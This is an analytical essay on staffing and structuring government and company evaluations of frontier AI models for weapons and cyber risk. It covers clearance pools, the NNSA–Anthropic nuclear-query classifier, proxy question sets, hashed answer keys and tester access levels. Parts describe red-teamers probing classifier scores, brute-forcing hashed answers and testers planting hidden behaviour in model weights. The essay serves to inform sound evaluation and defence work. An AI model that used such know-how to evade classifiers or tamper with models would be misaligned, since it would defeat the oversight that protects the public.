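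If t is 5%, about 55 of the 1,100 virologists who could pass vetting already hold the right clearance or could get temporary access, before allowing for willingness. That would be one in every 25,000 people who were eligible at Top Secret level in 2019, which seems plausible but is far from a measurement.

The central estimate is eight people. The lowest and highest estimates are much less likely, since all five factors would have to be at their lowest or highest values together. The true number is probably between a handful and a few dozen. If virologists who already hold clearances are also the most willing to do classified work, it is more likely to be above eight than below.

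### A cyber specialist for an unclassified test

Suppose an AI company wants an expert in attacking networks for a 30-day test that uses no classified material. The expert needs no clearance, so c becomes the share of specialists who meet the company's nationality rule, and k becomes the share who pass its own vetting. Export law has broad exceptions for cyber work, so the company could lawfully use most foreign specialists who already have permission to work for it.

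| Factor | Low | Central | High | Data behind the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: specialists in the US | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | None |
| c: meet the company's nationality rule | 40% | 90% | 100% | 39% of new computer scientists are citizens or green-card holders |
| k: could pass company vetting | 80% | 90% | 98% | None |
| w: would take the work | 3% | 10% | 30% | None |
| t: could start in time | 20% | 40% | 70% | None |
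| **N: people left** | **6** | **320** | **6,200** | |

E is especially uncertain because NCSES has no separate category for cybersecurity and many skilled hackers have no doctorate. The low value of c assumes that the company accepts only US persons and that cyber specialists resemble new computer science graduates. The second assumption may well be wrong, since people who learned the work in the American military are mostly citizens.

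Despite that uncertainty, the central estimate is about 40 times the one for virologists, mainly because 40% of willing specialists could start in time, compared with 5% of willing virologists. E is also five times larger.

### Which factor matters most

In the next table, one factor changes at a time and the others stay at their central values. The "no limit" columns show the result if everyone met the requirement.

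| Factor changed | Virologists, low to high | Virologists, no limit | Cyber specialists, low to high | Cyber specialists, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 4–17 | Not applicable | 97–970 | Not applicable |
| c | 7–10 | 13 | 140–360 | 360 |
| k | 7–9 | 10 | 290–350 | 360 |
| w | 3–22 | 55 | 97–970 | 3,200 |
| t | 3–25 | 170 | 160–570 | 810 |

Starting clearances early would make far more virologists available for the classified test than ending the citizenship rule would. If every willing virologist had enough notice to get a clearance, the number available would rise from eight to about 170. Ending the citizenship rule would raise it only to 13, even if foreign virologists could pass vetting as easily as Americans.

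That conclusion applies to virologists as a group. If the one person with long experience of a particular virus is British, giving more Americans security clearances won't replace her expertise.

For the unclassified cyber test, the number of willing people matters most, and the estimate depends heavily on two figures for which there are no data. Citizenship matters mainly if the company chooses to use only US persons. That policy could cut the pool from 320 to 140, although export law would rarely require it for this work.

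### Adding skill in testing AI models

A virologist who has never tested a language model may give up when it refuses to answer, or may not realise that a different prompt would produce much better advice. A single evaluator therefore needs skill in both virology and model testing. If one in ten virologists has tested models seriously, the expected number of suitable people among the eight available is 0.8.

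Biologists who also have computing skills include a smaller share of Americans. NCSES reports that visa holders earned about 41% of bioinformatics doctorates and 36% of those in computational biology in 2024, compared with 25% in virology.

A pair of specialists is easier to find. If 1,000 people in the United States are good at testing frontier models, 40% of them are citizens, and the other shares are the same as for virologists, about three could join a classified test at short notice (1,000 × 0.4 × 0.85 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 2.6). The assumed 1,000 is probably the right order of magnitude, because the Institute for Law & AI says frontier companies employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security.

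The government could then form two or three pairs at most, because it would run out of model testers before it ran out of virologists. It might form fewer, because AI companies employ many of the testers and may not want to lend them. The institute also notes that the federal programme for borrowing staff from other organisations excludes for-profit companies.

Teaching a cleared virologist to test models would probably be quicker than getting a clearance for a model tester. But a few weeks of training wouldn't give her the experience of someone who tests new models every day.

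### Is the cleared workforce large enough?

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, argues that employers often face "a matching problem" rather than a true shortage. More than 3 million people in the Defense Department's records are eligible for classified work but don't currently do any. It proposes a "Clearance Ready Reserve" to keep in touch with people who leave cleared jobs, so that agencies can find them quickly. To find AI testers this way, agencies would look first to the national laboratories, defence contractors and former government staff.

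The Institute for Law & AI thinks most of the necessary expertise is outside government. After interviewing people in government, companies, universities and non-profit groups, it concluded that federal AI teams, including those at CAISI and the national laboratories, are generally small and overextended and lack the mix of skills that a major crisis would require. The reserve corps it proposes would clear outside experts in advance, whereas ClearanceJobs wants to make better use of people who have already been cleared.

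The 3 million figure is weak evidence about classified AI testing. According to ODNI, 1.29 million people in 2019 were eligible for access to classified information but did not have it, and only 132,102 of them were eligible at Top Secret level. Nearly 1.1 million were government employees or military personnel with lower clearances. If the mix is similar today, most of the people ClearanceJobs describes would need a further investigation before they could see Top Secret material, and few are likely to be virologists.

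Many people outside government hold clearances, so the institute's finding doesn't settle the matter either. The institute counts federally funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE as outside government, although both do classified work. Even if most expertise is outside federal agencies, enough experts could already be cleared.

The answer probably depends on the skill. People with clearances have almost all the knowledge of nuclear weapons and much of the hacking expertise, so ClearanceJobs is probably right that the main task in these subjects is to find them. Its argument is less convincing for biology, because most virologists have never needed a clearance. The institute has the better case on testing the newest models, because AI companies and their contractors get the most practice at it.

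Better data could remove much of the uncertainty about how many experts meet each requirement. The institute recommends that agencies inventory their staff's clearances and technical skills, including combined expertise in AI and biology. If the inventories also covered laboratories and contractors, officials could publish totals for each field without naming anyone.

Someone who looks well qualified in an inventory of experts may still test a model badly. Researchers could give cleared laboratory scientists and outside specialists the same unclassified model, tasks and time, then have graders compare the findings without knowing which group produced them. They could then give the cleared scientists two weeks of training and repeat the comparison on another model. If any advantage the outsiders had disappeared, agencies could rely mostly on people who already have clearances. If it remained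 large, agencies would need to clear more outsiders.

Testing bodies could also record how many experts they approach, how many decline and how many could start on the first day. A year of those records would replace the guesses for w and t, which have the greatest effect on the estimate for classified work.

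## Teams that divide cleared and uncleared work

Few people both know the secrets and can get the best performance out of a new model, so the organisers of a classified test may have to split the work between cleared and uncleared people. They must then decide who sees the prompts, the model's answers, the scoring guide, the scores and the model itself. The table compares five ways to divide the work.

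| Arrangement | Prompts and answers | Scoring guide | Scores | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff test a company's model in a closed setting | Cleared government staff | Cleared government staff | Government staff; the company gets a summary | The company supplies it and government staff use it |
| Cleared experts write and grade; uncleared engineers build the software | Experts see the real ones; engineers see stand-ins | Experts | Experts see every mark; engineers get the total | Both groups use it |
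| An unclassified question set tracks a classified one | Everyone sees the unclassified set; cleared staff see both | Same as for the questions | Everyone sees the unclassified scores; cleared staff see both | Both groups use it |
| The authors scramble the correct answers | Anyone who runs the test | The authors alone can read it | Anyone who runs the test | Anyone with access |
| Allied institutes test separately | Each institute sees its own | Each institute sees its own | Each sees its own, and they exchange conclusions | Both institutes, if the company agrees |

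### Government testers in a closed setting

When government staff test a company's model on closed computers, as CAISI's agreements allow, everyone else has to rely on their summary.

In 2026 US intelligence agencies worked with Anthropic to test whether its Mythos model could find weaknesses in the government's classified systems. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said in June that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. A model that can exploit flaws as well as find them could help almost anyone, rather than mainly skilled attackers. The NSA and Anthropic declined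 to comment, so outsiders can't tell which description is closer to the truth.

Testers could reduce this problem by agreeing on a template for the summary in advance. The AI Security Institute writes and approves a draft report, including the kinds of claims it expects to make, before it receives a model. In a classified test, the official who decides what may leave the closed system could approve the template at the same stage. The company would then know which results it would get, and nobody would have to negotiate over wording in the last days before a release.

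A closed test may also underestimate the model. The AI Security Institute considers it important to talk regularly with the company staff who know the model best. Those staff can teach government testers general techniques, but without clearances they can't look at a poor answer and suggest a better prompt. In its account of its first year, the institute also wrote that it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might be relevant to national security.

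### Anthropic and the nuclear weapons agency

The fullest public account of divided work concerns Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains America's nuclear weapons. In April 2024 NNSA staff began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons. They worked in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

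After a year of this, the two sides started building a classifier to pick out dangerous nuclear queries. The agency's staff used what they had learned to write a list of indicators that separate possible weapons development from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic's team, which turned it into the classifier.

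The agency couldn't give Anthropic its classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial examples. The agency supplied some sample prompts, and Anthropic used these to generate more, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of artificial prompts at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

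Anthropic's team therefore saw the indicators, the sample prompts, all the artificial prompts and the agency's comments on the results. The agency's experts saw the artificial prompts and the classifier's verdicts, and could compare both with what they knew from classified work. Anthropic's announcement does not say whether any of its own staff had clearances or read the transcripts of the secret red teaming.

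In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were nuclear weapons queries. In a set of 300, about 219 would be nuclear weapons queries and 81 would be harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the 219.

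The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless prompts would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 81 of them. Real conversations are also mostly harmless, unlike the test set. If there were 10,000 ordinary conversations about nuclear topics and ten about building a weapon, the classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 harmless conversations and nine or ten dangerous ones, so more than 90% of its alarms would be wrong.

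The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East and nuclear weapons, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately concerning, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier would catch subtler attempts. Anthropic reports that the classifier performed well on real traffic but gives no rates for that traffic.

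Anthropic also does not say whether it tested the classifier on prompts it had held out while adjusting it. If it used the same prompts for both, the test figures are probably too high. The figures also measure how well the company can spot a dangerous conversation, not how much the model could help a weapons programme. The secret red teaming examined how much the model could help, but Anthropic gives no score for it in its announcement.

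The partnership got useful knowledge out of a classified setting. The agency's experts didn't have to explain why each indicator mattered, and Anthropic's engineers could build and repair the classifier without knowing any secrets. Anthropic wrote that bridging the gap between a security agency and a private company was harder than the technical work. It planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

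The partnership's later history is less clear. *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (Axios, 2025) reported the classifier's launch on 21 August 2025. On 27 February 2026, after a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using the company's technology (*Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, PBS NewsHour, 2026). Agencies had six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that a spokesperson for the nuclear agency said only that the Energy Department was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts and uses. An order to stop using a company's products doesn't obviously forbid testing them for danger, but testers need the same access as any other user.

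Other agencies kept using Anthropic's models for a while. In April, two sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos Preview (cited in Katz, 2026, *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning*). The New York Times reported that the NSA had lost its access to Mythos by June because of the dispute (cited in iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems*). A political dispute can quickly end a closed testing programme that may have taken a year to produce useful results.

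On 30 June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, for information up to Secret level, including Restricted Data. It is the first cloud system with agency-wide approval for this kind of data, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The agency has described its purpose as supporting scientific computing and a wider Energy Department AI programme, not testing companies' models, though the system could presumably host such tests.

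### A score of 40 out of 100

A team can divide the work so that cleared experts write the questions and grade the answers, while uncleared engineers build the software that puts questions to the model. The engineers test the software on harmless stand-in questions, and a cleared operator then runs it on the real ones.

Suppose graders report that a model answered 40 of 100 classified questions correctly, and the engineers learn nothing else. The model may not have known the other 60 answers, the software may have cut some of them short, or some of the questions may have been ambiguous. The model's true score could be anywhere from 40%, if it knew none of those 60 answers, to 100%, if it would have answered them all correctly with working software and clear questions.

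The graders could narrow this range considerably by reading the failures. They might find 30 plainly wrong answers, 18 that stopped in mid-sentence and 12 that answered a reasonable reading of a badly worded question. Leaving out the 12 badly worded questions leaves 88. The software worked properly on 70 of those, and the model got 40 of the 70 right, or 57%. If it had done equally well on the 18 questions where its answer was cut off, it would have got about 50 of the 88 right. This estimate could be slightly high, because questions that need long answers may be harder. But if officials had decided to require stronger safeguards at a score of 50%, the original report would have wrongly reassured them.

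There are three ways to get this information to the engineers. The times in the table are assumptions.

| Method | What the engineers learn | What they still can't see | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written unclassified summary | The number of failures of each kind | The faulty answers themselves | About 10 hours of graders' time, plus an official's review |
| 20 stand-in questions | Full details of any software fault that also affects the stand-ins | Ambiguity in the real questions; gaps in secret knowledge | About 60 hours to write and check them |
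| One person cleared for both sides | The likely cause of almost every failure, in unclassified terms | The evidence behind her diagnosis | About 15 hours per run, and months if she needs a new clearance |

For the written summary, graders spend ten minutes on each failure and tick a box on a standard form. This is enough to correct the score and to show the engineers that answers are being cut short, but not to show why. The engineers may be able to find the cause in technical records that contain no part of the answer, such as error codes, if the official in charge agrees to release them.

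Stand-in questions let the engineers see the software fail. If it cuts short 18% of answers to these questions, as it does with the real ones, the fault has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 20 questions (1 − 0.82²⁰). If the stand-ins need shorter answers and the fault affects only 1% of them, that chance falls to 18%. The stand-ins should therefore match the real questions in length and format as well as subject.

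A person cleared for both sides of the work can compare the failed answers with the software's records, try a repair and rerun the test. She finds the fault fastest, but the team comes to depend on her. If each model takes her six working days, including repeat runs, four models arriving in the same month would take 24 working days, more than the month has. Colleagues may notice the bottleneck when she has to return from leave before the team can get results, or when nobody questions her diagnosis because nobody else can check it.

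The sensible combination that takes the fewest resources is to use stand-ins before the real test and the standard form after every run. This lets the doubly cleared person spend her time on failures that these methods don't explain. A second person should be able to replace her, even if they know less about the software.

### Repairs made blind

Engineers who can't see a fault may repair the wrong thing. In the example, they might guess that the software's limit on answer length was too low and raise it. The score then rises from 40 to 47. If the standard form shows that the number of interrupted answers has fallen from 18 to zero, the repair probably worked. If 18 answers still stop mid-sentence, something else raised the score, and the engineers should not keep the change on the strength of the higher score alone.

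Repeated attempts can also produce a better score by luck. If each of 100 answers had an independent 40% chance of being right, the best of ten identical runs would score about 47 or 48 on average. Real models give the same answer to many questions every time, so the effect would usually be smaller. The AI Security Institute guards against a related problem by improving its methods on one set of tasks and reporting results on another. A classified test can do the same if the cleared experts write enough questions to keep some in reserve.

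More detailed summaries would make these repairs easier, but a series of them could reveal a secret. A first report might give only the total. A second might show that most failures concern one stage of production, and a third that a new model now succeeds at that stage. Someone with all three could work out which stage officials consider difficult and which model to use for it. The official who reviews each report therefore needs a record of everything the team has released. When she starts removing details she allowed a month earlier, the team has probably released as much as it safely can.

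Researchers could fairly easily measure how much all these restrictions hinder a team's work. They could hide known faults in the software and questions of an unclassified test, then give it to several teams. Some teams would see everything, while others would see only the total, the standard form or a set of stand-ins. Comparing how many faults each team found, and how long it took, would replace the assumptions in the table with evidence. Anthropic's work with the nuclear agency can't provide that evidence because it had no comparison team.

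### Unclassified questions that track secret ones

Unclassified stand-in questions can help engineers repair software even if they don't predict a model's score on the classified questions. A more ambitious plan is to write an unclassified set whose scores rise and fall with those on the classified set. Companies could then run the unclassified set weekly during training and save the classified test for models that do unusually well.

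Cleared staff would have to run both the unclassified and classified question sets on several models to check how closely the scores track each other. In an invented example, four models score 20, 35, 50 and 65 on the unclassified set and 10, 18, 27 and 36 on the classified one, so the classified score is consistently about half the unclassified score. A fifth model then scores 70 and 62. An uncleared company would see only a small improvement over the fourth model and might skip the classified test, even though the classified score has risen sharply.

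Two question sets that agree on old models may not agree on new ones, so the cleared staff need to repeat the check with every generation. They should worry if the two sets rank models in a different order, or if the score on one changes a lot while the score on the other does not. If scores rise only on the open set, its questions may have leaked into training data.

The method should work better in some subjects than others. A model that improves at ordinary network attacks may well improve at secret ones too, since both use similar skills. Questions about civil reactors can test whether a model is good at nuclear physics, but not whether it can fill in weapon details the government has kept out of the public literature.

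Researchers already write public test questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, released in 2024, has more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and is meant to leave out anything too dangerous to publish. A high score is a reason to look more closely at a model, but it doesn't show how the model would do on a classified test. Similarly, the AI Security Institute treats it as an open scientific question how far its quick automated tests predict the results of slower work with experts, and when they would wrongly suggest that a model is safe.

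Even if scores on the open questions predict scores on the classified ones well, officials could find it hard to share how the two correspond. If they told companies that 65 on the open set means 36 on the classified one, anyone with the open questions could estimate how well a model does on the classified ones. Officials could instead publish only the open score above which a company should ask for the classified test.

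### Scrambled answers

Another method lets anyone run a test without being able to read its answer key. In 2023 Paul Bricman proposed a version called "hashmarking", which uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, but the only practical way to recover the text from the string is to guess it.

The test pairs each published question with a hash of its correct answer. A tester puts the question to a model and applies the same hash function to the reply. If the two hashes match, the model was right. If they don't, the tester learns only that it was wrong. She sees the prompt, the model's reply and the score, and never needs the answer key.

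The reply must match the stored answer exactly. "Half a litre" doesn't match "500 ml", so each question has to specify units, spelling and format. This method works for a number or a name, but it can't grade a two-page explanation, give credit for a partly correct plan or show whether a wrong answer was close. Much of the danger in a model's advice lies in detailed troubleshooting that needs a human grader or a rubric.

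Short answers are also easy to guess. If the answer is a whole number between 1 and 10,000, a computer can try every possibility almost instantly. Authors can choose a deliberately slow hash function, but even at one second per guess, trying all 10,000 numbers would take less than three hours. They can also hash several answers together. Three answers with 1,000 possibilities each give a billion combinations, which would take about 32 years to try at that speed. But an attacker with 10,000 computers would need little more than a day, and a model that took the test without cheating would get no credit unless it had all three answers right.

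AI makes guessing even easier, because a model can suggest the most plausible answers first. The published hash then confirms which one is correct. For nuclear secrets, this would defeat the purpose of the Energy Department's refusal to confirm or deny anything, so officials would be unwise to publish even a hashed answer. They could instead keep the answers on a government server that limits attempts and returns only a total score. Companies would then have to trust the server's operators, and the method would lose most of its advantage over an ordinary closed test.

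Scrambled answers are therefore best for unclassified facts that are hard to guess and that testers would rather not publish. Scrambling could keep these answers out of training data while letting a foreign or uncleared tester run the questions, but it is a poor substitute for cleared graders.

### Allies who compare conclusions

Two governments can each test a model with their own secret questions, then share their conclusions without revealing their threat intelligence. Export law may still restrict what American testers can send abroad. The AI Security Institute signed an agreement with its American counterpart and began joint testing in its first year. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, based on separate but complementary tests.

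Both institutes have also tested the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Anthropic let government red-teamers see the scores that its classifiers gave to their prompts, and spoke to them daily in critical phases. It says that this openness helped the testers find weaknesses faster. That is the company's own judgement, but it is plausible, since a tester who sees a score fall from 0.9 to 0.6 knows that her last change helped, even if the model still refuses.

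An institute can also share its access with cleared colleagues in its own government. According to Katz, the NSA's British counterparts said in April 2026 that they had access to Mythos through UK AISI. This way, an allied government can apply its own intelligence to an American model without the American government or the company seeing its questions.

Conclusions alone are hard to compare. If the American team rates a model's biological risk as "moderate" and the British team rates it as "low", they may have asked different questions, used different versions of the model or meant different things by the words. Adding the same 50 unclassified questions to both tests would help them find the cause. If the model gets 31 right in the American test and 30 in the British one, the two teams are probably running it in much the same way, and the disagreement probably comes from the classified questions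 or the rating scale. If it gets 31 right in one test and 18 in the other, they should check the software for faults before discussing the biological risk.

Agreement between the teams can also be misleading. Two institutes that rely on the same intelligence about attackers may have the same blind spot, so two reassuring reports are weaker evidence than they appear. The teams could at least tell each other which threats they tested and whether they used shared intelligence.

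### Protecting the model from its testers

Many of the uncleared people on these teams work for outside organisations. The developer has to give them enough access to do the job without making the model easy to steal. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts on this problem, with support from Google. Their report covers testing companies and independent researchers but not government testers, so its recommendations apply to only part of a mixed team.

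The report describes "grey-box" access, a level between sending prompts alone and having full access to the weights. A grey-box tester might see the probability the model assigned to each word of its answer, or train it further on her own examples. The report then rates how much each kind of access adds to particular risks. It rates the added risk of model theft as medium for someone who can only send prompts and high for someone who can read the weights. Permission to change the model's internals carries the most risk overall, because a tester or an intruder could remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour.

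Test data and results have some of the lowest ratings overall, but a high one for accidental exposure. This matters for a divided team because it makes extra copies of its material as stand-ins, summaries and error records. The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and ask for data on real incidents to improve them. They do cite one serious leak, in which Meta's whole LLaMA model, including its weights, appeared on a public file-sharing network soon after Meta released it to approved researchers in February 2023.

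The report recommends secure computing environments that stop data from leaving, passwords that expire automatically when a test ends, and access that varies with a tester's clearance or the scope of her work. For unclassified testing, scope is the better basis for access, because a clearance doesn't show how much access a tester's work requires.

The report's recommendation that developers and evaluators log and review testing sessions could cause trouble in classified work. The AI Security Institute wants companies to guarantee that they will not log its prompts, so that its tests stay valid. A compromise would be to record who connected, when, and how much data left the system, while the evaluators keep the prompts and answers themselves.

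The other recommendation is that evaluators report any dangerous ability to the developer within a fixed number of hours. A cleared tester who finds one in a classified test may commit an offence if she describes it to an uncleared engineer. The evaluator and developer could agree beforehand on the form of an unclassified warning. In it, the evaluator would name only the model and the general subject, and ask the developer to delay release and send a cleared employee. A developer with no cleared employees would have to decide whether to delay release without knowing what the tester found.
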